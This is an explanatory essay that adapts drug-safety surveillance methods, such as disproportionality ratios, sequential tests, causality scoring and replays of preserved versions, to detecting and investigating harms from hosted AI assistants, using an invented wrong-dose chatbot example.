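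Masking may be a bigger problem for AI than for medicines. Drug databases cover thousands of products, so analysts can drop one and still have plenty to compare with, but a handful of companies supply most of the widely used AI assistants. The nearest medical parallel may come from a study of attention-deficit drugs in children, *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, in which one drug, methylphenidate, made up 51.3 percent of the comparison pool. When the researchers compared the other drugs directly with methylphenidate, those drugs' signals became 4.8 times as strong. They also compared methylphenidate with all drugs given to children and still found no strong signal for it. An AI regulator could copy both checks, for instance by comparing a dominant assistant with other software that gives medical information.

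But narrowing the comparison can make masking worse. The leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel had 70 reports of anaemia against 23 expected. Because leukaemia itself causes anaemia, the comparison was then restricted to patients with leukaemia, and the excess disappeared (33 against 36). But three drugs associated with anaemia accounted for about a third of the comparison reports in that narrower group, so the restriction had increased the masking. Comparing a medical chatbot only with other medical chatbots could hide a fault in the same way if most of them shared it.

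### Publicity and coordinated reports

Publicity alone can create an alert. Before 1999, the World Health Organization's database held one report linking autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent and since retracted paper had claimed a link, there were 42, when only 0.4 were expected. Reports of autism after other vaccines rose too.

Analysts check for the effect of publicity by plotting the ratio over time. If it jumps just after a news story and the drug hasn't changed, publicity is the likely explanation. This reasoning is much weaker for a hosted AI system, because the jump might also mean that the vendor released a faulty update that week. The story may even be about the update. An analyst would need a dated list of changes to compare the two explanations, and even that may not separate them if the story and the update came at the same time.

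Another approach is to adjust the counts for public attention. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfake incidents, using worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. But people also search more for a subject when it is doing more harm, so the adjustment can remove part of what the analyst wants to find. Abraham and colleagues judged such models inadequate for measuring risk and proposed that a panel of experts interpret the results.

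Reports from a common source are harder to handle, because all the formulas above count each report as separate evidence. The cancer drug docetaxel has 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, compared with an expected 101. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that most of them arrived in 2018 and 2019, and that 95 percent listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, "injury" and emotional distress. That combination appeared only six other times in the database. The most likely source is a single lawsuit. Without the cluster, 67 reports remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

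The people in the docetaxel reports may well have suffered what the reports described, but somebody who wanted to fabricate an alert would need few reports. If an assistant had an unremarkable 10 wrong-dose reports among 1,000, adding 11 invented ones would raise its PRR to 2.1 and satisfy the usual test. A campaign could also hide a real signal by flooding the database with trivial complaints about an assistant until its dangerous failures became a small share of the total. The docetaxel cluster was conspicuous because its reports were nearly identical, but a language model can easily write a thousand complaints that don't resemble one another.

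For drugs, a more robust remedy is to repeat the analysis with reports from health professionals only. Doing so cut the inflated ratio for the HIV medicine tenofovir disoproxil to 6.3. Removing only the reports that lawyers had filed would not have been enough, because people recruited by law firms often report as consumers or leave their occupation blank. The lower figure is reasonably close to the ratios from Canada's database (6.2) and Japan's (10.5), which receive fewer reports from such recruitment. However, the restriction can make a harm harder to detect when patients care about it more than doctors do. Health professionals filed only about a third of the hair-loss reports in *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia*, a study of cancer drugs, and docetaxel's signal was much weaker in their reports.

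Chatbot users have no equivalent of the health professional. The best substitute is probably to repeat the analysis with authenticated reports only. This would still include staged reports, and it would over-represent harms to people who know how to save a conversation.

### A test that runs as reports arrive

Disproportionality analysis compares products. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test to identify groups of people whom a single product harms unusually often. The test is meant for a database devoted to one system, such as a lender's loan software, where anyone who thinks the system has treated them badly can file a report.

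The test compares each group's share of everyone who used the system with its share of the reports. If women under 30 make up 10 percent of applicants and 20 percent of the people who report, they are over-represented by a factor of 2. The analyst chooses a threshold factor, β, and the software raises an alarm for any group whose over-representation clearly exceeds it.

Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator will want to check the results continually. Anyone who checks an ordinary statistical test often enough will eventually get a significant result by chance. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues use avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. For each group, the software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. Suppose the group makes up 5 percent of users and β is 2, so that the null hypothesis allows it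 at most 10 percent of the reports. At the largest permitted bet, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.9, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share of reports is 10 percent, the stake will stay the same on average (0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1). If its true share is 30 percent, the stake will grow quickly.

The alarm sounds when the stake reaches the number of groups divided by the error rate the analyst will tolerate. With 29 groups and a 10 percent error rate, the threshold is 290. A stake that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 290 chance of reaching 290, however long the test runs, so the chance of even one false alarm across the 29 groups is at most 10 percent. In the example with a true share of 30 percent, an alarm would typically come after about 50 reports.

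An alarm establishes over-representation among reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, one needs an assumption about who reports. Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of harms. It reflects people who were harmed and kept quiet, as well as people who reported without having been harmed. A group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, then follows from a short calculation:

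relative risk = over-representation among reports ÷ (the group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ the average one)

If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers the harm at least 40 percent more often than average. The investigator needs only a limit on how far the group's reporting can exceed the average, not the fraction of people who report. This is a much weaker requirement, although the limit still has to come from outside the database.

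Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order they arrived. With β set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only until the 80th report, on 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group at highest risk. But the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis, and they had to estimate how many people in each group were vaccinated by multiplying the figures for age and sex.

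Their second trial used 2019 home loan applications to three large American lenders. The harm was refusing a loan to someone whose debts were low compared with their income. The 115 groups combined race, sex and age. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about which refused applicants would complain. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

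| β | Applicants with healthy finances complain most | Every refused applicant complains | Applicants with healthy finances complain least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The betting test found groups with a raised risk even when the people with the best grounds for complaint were the least likely to complain. It needed far more reports as β rose, and at the strictest setting one of the 100 simulated runs had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. A faster, approximate test did worse when β was 1.6 and applicants with healthy finances complained least. It raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Some groups' report-to-incidence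 ratios in that simulation were as high as 2.7 times the average, so a group could be over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.6 without having a raised risk.

### Treating versions as the groups

Dai and colleagues mention that a group in their test could consist of everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. They don't apply the test to versions of an AI system, but it extends naturally to them. Each group would be the conversations that one version handled, and its base share would be that version's share of use.

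In the dosage example, suppose the faulty version handled a quarter of the month's questions about children's medicine. It accounts for all 30 wrong-dose reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 4. If people were at most twice as likely as average to report its errors, its relative risk was at least 2. The calculation requires the version's share of the relevant questions, which only the vendor knows. Its share of all conversations could be misleading, since parents may ask about medicines more often in a week when a winter virus is spreading.

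Having many versions is a smaller problem than having short-lived ones, which attract few reports. With 200 versions instead of 29 groups, the betting test's stake would have to reach 2,000 instead of 290, but a growing stake rises from 290 to 2,000 fairly quickly.

The test can't flag a version that handles too large a share of the use. If the faulty version had handled 80 percent of the questions, it would be over-represented by a factor of only 1.25 even if every report were about it, so with β at 1.4 there would never be an alarm. The test would also miss a fault that every version shares. It therefore suits a new update that causes trouble while its share of use is still small. An old fault is harder to catch, because the faulty version becomes over-represented only after another version has replaced it and handled many questions without similar reports. Such faults still require the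 comparison with other companies' systems.

Patching also makes the assumption about reporting harder to justify. Young men and older women received vaccines during the same weeks, so a news story about myocarditis could reach both groups. Versions of a hosted system mostly follow one another, so comparing two versions usually means comparing two periods. If a newspaper covers the wrong doses and the vendor installs its filter the next day, the old version's errors will attract a burst of late reports, while errors the filter misses may go unreported because readers believe the problem has been solved. The venlafaxine coverage in New Zealand suggests that publicity could make people four times as likely as average to report the old version's errors. If it did, that version's fourfold over-representation would be no evidence of extra risk.

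Dai and colleagues explain that variants of their test can handle base shares that change over time, but these variants don't help when the tendency to report changes together with the version. The two are easiest to separate when both versions run at the same time, as they did while OpenAI was restoring the earlier GPT-4o to free users before paying ones, because users of both versions were reading the same news on the same day. Free and paying users may still differ in how readily they complain, so the comparison would be much cleaner if a vendor assigned users to the old or the new version at random.

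## Testing whether the system caused the event

An unusually high share of wrong-dose reports gives a regulator reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the assistant made any particular child ill. Drug regulators face the same problem and address it partly by judging individual cases, where the most persuasive evidence usually comes from stopping the drug and then giving it again. Investigators can run a similar test on a hosted AI system, and far more often, if somebody has kept the version that produced the answer.

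### How assessors judge a drug reaction

Suppose a patient starts an antibiotic and gets a rash two days later. An assessor checks whether the timing is plausible, since an allergic rash can appear within days but a cancer can't. The assessor also looks for other causes, such as a virus or another new medicine. The next step is to see whether the rash clears when the patient stops the drug (dechallenge) and sometimes whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again (rechallenge).

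The World Health Organization (WHO) and its monitoring centre in Uppsala sort suspected drug reactions into six categories. A "certain" case needs plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after the patient stops the drug and, where a rechallenge is appropriate, a recurrence. The definitions used by Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, also require a recognisable effect or a clearly identifiable event (*Adverse Reaction Reporting*, 2013). A "probable" case doesn't need a rechallenge. A case is "possible" if an illness or another drug could also explain it, and "unlikely" if another explanation is much better. Assessors call a case "conditional" while they wait for more information and "unassessable" if they can't judge it.

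The Naranjo score, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, replaces some of this judgement with points for the answers to ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury caused by drugs, gives the full form. The rash would score 1 point because it is a known reaction to the antibiotic, 2 because it began after the first dose, 1 because it cleared when the patient stopped taking the drug, 2 because the assessor had ruled out other causes and 1 because a doctor recorded it. The total of 7 makes the antibiotic a "probable" cause. If the rash returned when the patient took the antibiotic again, the total would rise to 9, the threshold for "definite".

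Rechallenge can be persuasive even in a single case. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) cites a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, within weeks of a tetanus vaccination on three occasions. The FDA's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* accepts that one well-documented report with a positive rechallenge can be a signal, but warns that assessors can rarely be highly certain about an individual case.

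Doctors have good reason not to repeat a drug that may have hurt somebody, so evidence from repeating one is scarce. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge, meaning the reaction returned when the drug was given again, in only 6,228 of 1,484,350 cases in the FDA's 2024 data, or 0.4 percent.

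### How often assessors agree

The Toronto researchers designed their score because assessors often disagreed. Two physicians and four pharmacists first judged 63 suspected reactions using the usual definitions. Pairs of assessors chose the same category in 38 to 63 percent of cases, according to the study's abstract, which the Brazilian health institute Fiocruz reproduces. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. With the score, the same people agreed in 83 to 92 percent of cases and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86, according to *Naranjo Algoritması* (2013), a Turkish page about the method.

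Later users have seldom agreed so well. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, had a pharmacist and three trained pharmacy students judge 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.20 with the Naranjo score and 0.36 with the WHO categories. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, used more experienced assessors in South Africa, who worked in pairs that varied from case to case. The two assessors chose the same WHO category in 34 of 48 cases, for a kappa of 0.61, but agreed on only 22 of the cases when they used a newer flowchart from Liverpool. Ball and colleagues report that even when FDA researchers reduced the choice to two groups of categories, all three assessors agreed on just 61 percent of reports.

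Assessors seem to agree more with practice. The three experts in the study by Ha and colleagues missed their target kappa of 0.50 in a pilot, discussed their disagreements and then reached 0.64 in another pilot and 0.76 in the main study. Criteria written for a particular harm may also improve agreement. In a study that LiverTox cites, two reviewers judged 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on 45 percent with the Naranjo score and 72 percent with a scale designed for liver injury. Assessors of AI incidents would probably agree more often with a checklist for wrong doses than with one meant to cover every harm a chatbot can do.

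### Two links to establish

Unlike a drug, which acts directly on the body, a chatbot's answer harms a child only if a parent believes it and acts on it. An investigator therefore has to establish both that the system produced the answer and that the answer led to the child's illness.

WHO distinguishes whether a vaccine can cause an event from whether it did so in a particular person. Similarly, a replay, which runs the reported conversation many times on a known version, can show that the version sometimes gives the wrong dose, but not that this parent received one. The best evidence for that is a matching entry in the vendor's log. WHO's nearest example is a patient with meningitis whose spinal fluid contains the virus strain used in a mumps vaccine, which proves that the vaccine caused the illness.

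An investigator cannot tell from a log or a replay whether the answer made the child ill. The investigator also needs to know how much medicine the parent gave, when the symptoms began, whether a blood test found a toxic level and whether the child already had a virus. Another question is what the parent would have done without the assistant, since a relative may have suggested the same dose. The WHO categories and the drug assessor's questions about timing and alternative causes are still useful here.

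The link between a system's answers and the harm is hardest to judge when the harm builds slowly. If a depressed person gets worse during weeks of conversation, replays might show that the assistant often encouraged hopeless thoughts, but not whether the person would have recovered with better answers. Studies of many users could help establish whether such conversations can do harm, but there might still be no firm answer about a particular person.

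### A patch as a dechallenge

Much of the evidence that drug assessors use has a counterpart for judging the link between an AI system and an output. The points in this table come from the Naranjo score and show how much weight drug assessors give each kind of evidence, but nobody should add them up for a chatbot.

| Evidence about a drug | Points if yes / no | Counterpart for a hosted AI system |
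|---|---|---|
| The reaction began after the drug | +2 / −1 | The suspected version was running when the user got the answer |
| It improved when the patient stopped | +1 / 0 | The failure stopped after a patch |
| It returned when the patient took the drug again | +2 / −1 | The failure recurs in replays on a preserved version |
| Something else could have caused it | −1 / +2 | The user's saved instructions or an edited screenshot could explain the answer |
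| It returned with a placebo | −1 / +1 | The failure also occurs on a version without the suspected change |
| Objective evidence confirms it | +1 / 0 | The vendor's log contains the answer |

A patch resembles a dechallenge because the vendor removes a suspected cause and everyone sees whether the failure stops. But a narrow fix can stop the reports without removing the cause. In the invented dosage example, the filter catches the common wording, but the model behind it is as faulty as before. The LiverTox instructions for the Naranjo score deal with a similar problem in medicine. If a rash clears after a general treatment, the assessor gives no point for improvement, because the treatment could have cleared the rash whatever its cause.

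Reports may also stop because news coverage has shifted to other topics. Vendors tend to patch after a burst of complaints, and these bursts usually subside even without a patch.

Vendors often ship several changes together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an event. For example, Anthropic's overlapping changes to Claude Code looked from outside like one general decline. A vendor that has preserved earlier versions can undo the changes one at a time, but even that can mislead when changes interact. Suppose wrong doses occur only when a new system prompt and a new model run together. Undoing either change ends the failure, so each looks like the sole cause, yet adding either one alone to the old version does nothing, which makes both look harmless.

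*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in multi-step AI agents when two steps jointly cause a failure. Shah addresses it by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In a simulated test where two steps were equally responsible, the method assigned them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. A vendor could apply the same method to product changes, and with three changes it could test all eight combinations.

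### A procedure for replay

Replaying the event on a preserved version of the system resembles a rechallenge, but puts no patient at risk. Investigators can also repeat it thousands of times and vary the wording, which no doctor could do with a drug. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Define the failure in advance. For the dosage fault, it could be any dose above the label's maximum for the child's weight, which software can check.
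2. Restore the old version in full, with the user's settings and memory as they were. Set the date back too, because some vendors put the current date in the system prompt, and *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that these hidden dates affect the output.
3. Write rewordings before seeing any results. The set that Canesse and colleagues used, with paraphrases, translations and misspellings, is a good model. Add similar questions that the system should answer normally.
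4. Run the original and reworded conversations on the old version and the patched one, in random order and on the same kind of hardware. Anyone who grades answers by hand should not know which version wrote them.
5. If a version from before the suspected update survives, run the conversations on that as well. It plays the part of the placebo. If it fails just as often, the update didn't introduce the fault.

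The results of the first four steps usually fit one of these patterns:

| Old version | Patched version, original wording | Patched version, rewordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The patch did not work |
| Fails | No failures | Fails | Narrow fix |
| Fails | No failures | No failures | General fix, if the system still answers properly |
| No failures | No failures | No failures | A false report, a failure too rare to appear, or a replay that left something out |

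The filter in the dosage example would produce the pattern of a narrow fix. Investigators should count the filter's advice to ask a pharmacist separately from correct doses. Otherwise, a system that refuses every question about medicine will look fully repaired.

### How many replays are enough

At a failure rate of 1 in 200, about 600 replays give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05).

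If a fault affects 14 percent of answers, twenty replays will still all come back clean about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). As a rough rule, *n* clean replays rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n*.

Showing that a patch made a difference takes more work. Suppose investigators replay both versions equally often, and the old one fails six times while the patched one never fails. If the patch had changed nothing, each failure would be equally likely to come from either version. The chance that all six would come from the same version is 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent limit for significance. With five failures the chance is just over 6 percent, so investigators need at least six failures.

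If the old version fails once in 200 replays, 1,200 replays would produce six failures on average, but almost half the time they would produce fewer. With 1,600 replays, the average would be eight, and the chance of getting at least six would be 81 percent. The test therefore needs about 1,600 replays of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level if the patch stopped the failures.

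The numbers depend heavily on how common the failure is and how much of it the patch removes:

| Failure rate in the old version | Replays for a 95% chance of one failure | Replays of each version if the patch stops all failures | Replays of each version if the patch halves the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 80 | 430 |
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 1,600 | 9,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 47,000 |

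A vendor could easily replay a short question about a dose several thousand times and have software check the answers. Testing for a rare failure in a long conversation that a human must grade would cost much more.

The patch may not have removed the fault completely, even if the difference is significant. After 1,600 clean replays, the patched version could still give a wrong dose in up to about 1 of every 530 answers. If parents asked the question 600,000 times, that would be as many as 1,100 wrong doses.

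Investigators also have to decide how to divide the replays between rewordings. Running one rewording 1,600 times shows only how the system handles that sentence. If they instead run twenty rewordings 80 times each, they would almost certainly expose any that fails 1 time in 10, but the result still applies only to the twenty that somebody thought of.

### Conversations that cannot be repeated exactly

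These calculations assume that investigators can recreate the conditions of the original conversation, which is fairly easy for a single question to a system without memory or tools. Even then, the answers will vary from run to run, and Shah points out that users may not be able to set the temperature on some current models.

Long conversations are harder to replay because each message depends on the ones before it. If a replay starts from the beginning and the assistant's second answer comes out differently, the user's recorded reply may no longer make sense. The usual solution is to keep the recorded conversation fixed up to the reported answer and regenerate only that answer. But this can miss the cause if the conversation went wrong twenty messages earlier.

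To find where a conversation went wrong, investigators can restart it from several points, generate a new answer at each one and continue with software playing the user. Shah developed this method for agents. An early step can seem important merely because restarting there gives every later step another chance to turn out well, so Shah looks for the last step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome. With a chatbot, the result would also depend on how well the software imitated the user.

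The assistant's memory can change as soon as the conversation ends. If the assistant has since learned the child's correct weight, a replay from the same account may give the right dose. Web searches cause a similar problem, because the pages that misled the assistant may have changed or disappeared. Investigators need copies of the memory and the search results as they were during the conversation.

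Agents add more sources of variation between runs. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems doing web tasks. When they reran a task from the start, the same failure came back only 68 percent of the time, although they had repaired nothing and the temperature was zero. When they replayed the recorded results up to a chosen point and ran the system live from there, it came back 81 percent of the time. So if an agent's failure doesn't recur in a rerun, that is poor evidence of a fix.

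Recording a run helps, but it doesn't always make an exact replay possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replays for 70 of 94 recorded runs by coding agents. Most of the other replays failed when a command printed something that changes every time, such as a random code.

Sometimes investigators can test a patch without repeating the whole run. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present software that records each exchange between an agent and its model or tools, then plays back some exchanges while running others live. In one example, a trading agent receives a request worth about $1,000 but sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. They played back the agent's decision to sell, ran the trading tool and the agent's next step live, and confirmed that a new limit blocked the sale. All six test cases used simulated models, so the results show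 that the playback works but not how often a real hosted model would repeat its mistake.

### When the old version is gone

Often nobody outside the vendor can run the old version, and sometimes the vendor can't either. But vendors let business customers request some models by a dated name. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) quotes OpenAI's assurance that it won't change such a "pinned" model in ways that affect its outputs. A pinned model may have the same weights as the one in the app, but it lacks the app's system prompt and filters. If the pinned model gives the wrong dose, the fault is probably in the weights. If it doesn't, the app may still have given the answer the parent reported.

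If investigators have no copy of the system to run, they can compare what happened before and after the patch. The best evidence is the system's answers, if the vendor has kept them. Grading 1,600 answers from before the patch and 1,600 from after it has about the same statistical power as the replays, provided the questions are similar. Complaint counts are weaker evidence, because publicity and the number of users may have changed in the same week.

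A comparison group helps separate the patch's effect from other causes. Suppose complaints fall from 20 to 8 per 100,000 users in the patched app, and from 10 to 5 in another service that uses the same model without the patch. Complaints halved in the unpatched service, so the app's rate would probably have fallen to about 10 anyway. The patch then accounts for the drop from 10 to 8, a 20 percent reduction, rather than for the app's full 60 percent drop. This assumes that, without the patch, complaints would have fallen by the same proportion in both groups.

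Vaccine researchers also use the self-controlled case series, which Ball and colleagues warn relies on strong assumptions. The method includes only people who had the harmful event and compares different periods in each person's life. Fixed differences between people, such as sex or long-term illness, therefore cancel out, and researchers don't need to know how many people received the vaccine.

Suppose 50 families who regularly use the assistant each had one child treated for a medicine overdose over 200 days, and the faulty version was running on 20 of those days. If the version made no difference, about 5 of the overdoses should fall within the 20 days. If 15 did, the rate was 0.75 a day while the faulty version was running, about 3.9 times the rate of 0.19 a day on the other days.

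The main difficulty is that a hosted system usually changes for everyone at once. People get vaccinated on different dates, by contrast, so a winter outbreak comes before the injection for some and after it for others. If an outbreak happened during the faulty version's 20 days, more parents would give medicine, and overdoses would rise even if every answer were correct. A gradual release would help because families would get the faulty version at different times.

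Investigators could instead look at the days after each family's own conversations about medicine. But parents ask about medicine because a child is already ill, so hospital visits would cluster after these conversations whatever the assistant said. A fairer comparison would be between the days after a conversation with the faulty version and the days after one with another version. The method also requires that observation continue after the harm. If a parent closes the account after an overdose, the vendor has no record of what happened next, so hospital records would be a better source than the vendor's data.

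Investigators should keep reports about deleted versions, even though many will remain unassessable. WHO gives the example of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Trials had found no statistically significant serious side effects, but after the United States approved the vaccine in 1998, some infants developed a bowel obstruction. At first nobody could tell whether the vaccine was the cause. Investigators then found a higher risk among vaccinated infants, and US advisers stopped recommending the vaccine in October 1999. Unresolved chatbot reports can be useful in the same way. If they describe the same wrong dose across several deleted versions, the current version may well have the same fault, and investigators can still test for it.

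## Counting use and searching for harm actively

A regulator can't calculate an error rate from the thirty wrong-dose reports in the invented example alone. It also needs a fuller count of the wrong answers and a figure for exposure, meaning how much people used the system in circumstances where the harm could occur. For the dosage fault, exposure is the number of questions about children's medicine that the faulty version answered. The number of account holders would be a poor substitute.

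Self-driving cars show how much exposure matters. According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage on US roads in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. Few AI products have a measure of use as natural as miles. Abraham and colleagues had to measure the use of eight deepfake programs by their "stars" from programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are at best a rough guide to how often anyone runs the programs.

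### Searching health records

Voluntary reports about vaccines come with no count of the people vaccinated and no fair comparison group (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). To address these gaps, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health plans set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990, which searches medical records instead of waiting for reports. A study number links each health plan member's vaccinations to later diagnoses in clinics, emergency departments and hospitals. Researchers can count vaccinated people who stayed well, and they can find a seizure even if nobody suspected the vaccine.

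At first they used the records for one-off studies. Officials wanted faster answers after it took a long time to discover that rofecoxib caused heart attacks and that RotaShield caused bowel obstructions. More than 500,000 infants had received RotaShield before its withdrawal. In 2005 the Datalink began a weekly search called rapid cycle analysis. Each health plan counts the people vaccinated that week and the cases of a few chosen illnesses, by age and sex. The FDA has built a similar programme, the Sentinel System, for the medical products it regulates. It first tried out the idea in a pilot, which Mini-Sentinel's *Mini Sentinel Methods Sequential Testing Report* (2011) describes.

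An active search covers only illnesses that somebody has chosen in advance. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. The search would have missed a harm outside those lists, so it can't replace voluntary reports, but it can check them. Soon after US regulators licensed the meningitis vaccine Menactra in 2005, a few reports described Guillain-Barré syndrome in people who had received it. The Datalink's weekly counts showed no excess cases. Davis says the counts, though still small, reassured officials enough to let vaccination continue while they planned a larger study.

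### The test for weekly counts

The Datalink's weekly test, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), accounts for repeated looks at the data, as the betting test of Dai and colleagues does. It compares the number of events found in the records, *c*, with the number expected if the vaccine made no difference, *μ*.

Suppose the vaccine multiplies the normal risk by RR, and the events follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The observed count is then more likely than it would be at normal risk by a factor of e^((1 − RR)μ) × RR^c. This factor is largest when RR equals c/μ. Putting that value in and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

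LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

The formula applies when *c* is larger than *μ*. Otherwise the LLR is 0, because the test looks only for extra harm. In this invented case, analysts expect one seizure a week among newly vaccinated children:

| Week | Expected so far (μ) | Observed so far (c) | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 4.13 |

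The analysts compare each LLR with a critical value fixed in advance. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact values. If monitoring stops once the expected count reaches 20, and the analysts accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole period, the critical value is 3.628. The test therefore raises a signal in week 4. This threshold is higher than it would be for a single test because each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. An analyst who looked only once, in week 3, would have called the result significant, since eight or more events would occur only 1.2 percent of the time when three are expected.

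Kulldorff and Silva also found that the test performs better when it can't signal on very small counts. Requiring at least six events before a signal lowers the critical value to 2.998 and raises the chance of detecting a true doubling of risk from 92.1 to 94.8 percent. The signal also comes slightly sooner on average.

An older version of the test required analysts to choose in advance what increase in risk to test for. Davis recalls that the Datalink's researchers reached opposite conclusions about one childhood vaccine, depending on whether they tested for a 20 percent increase or a doubling. Martin Kulldorff devised MaxSPRT to remove that choice by estimating the increase from the data.

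The same calculation would work for a new version of an AI assistant. Suppose earlier versions gave a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers. After 4,000 questions, the vendor would expect four wrong doses if the new version were no worse, and eleven would raise a signal. If the new version gave wrong doses four times as often, Kulldorff and Silva's tables imply that a signal would come after about 1,400 questions on average. A popular assistant could answer that many in hours, long before thirty parents had reported a problem. Unlike the tests on reports, this test doesn't require any assumption about who complains.

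The test does need a sound expected count. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that analysts usually estimate this count from past records, and that the basic test ignores the error in that estimate. If the old version's true error rate were 2 in 1,000, eleven wrong doses among 4,000 answers would be unremarkable.

### True and false alarms

In the Datalink's best-known success, weekly monitoring found extra seizures among children who got a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Fever caused nearly all the seizures, which occurred most often 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Children who got the combined vaccine had 1.98 times the seizure risk of children who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (95 percent interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analyses confirmed the result, and the CDC began recommending separate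 injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless a parent preferred the combined one.

In January 2023 the Datalink raised a signal for strokes among people aged 65 and over in the three weeks after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 vaccine. No other monitoring system found it, according to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*, and it faded over the next eight weeks. The analysts had compared the three weeks after vaccination with the next three, when vaccinated people seemed to have unusually few strokes, and a low comparison figure can make an ordinary one look high. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration* reports that the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and French researchers found no increased risk in their own data.

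False alarms like this are common. Yih and colleagues describe ten signals over three years, of which one led to a change in national policy and the other nine were spurious. The causes included poor estimates of the normal rate, unsuitable comparison groups, miscoded diagnoses and changes in how doctors recorded illnesses. MaxSPRT controls only false alarms caused by chance. A regulator who began counting AI failures this way should expect to spend much of its effort on false signals, and should not order a vendor to withdraw a version based on a signal alone.

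### Searching conversation records

The AI counterpart of a medical record is the vendor's conversation log. Nobody can read billions of messages, so vendors use classifiers to pick out the relevant ones.

The most detailed published example is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote guides to the signs of mental distress, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and estimated how often the signs appeared in ChatGPT:

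| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. Some people appear in more than one row. Platformer calculated that 0.07 percent of the more than 800 million weekly users at the time came to 560,000 people. By the same calculation, 0.15 percent would be 1.2 million.

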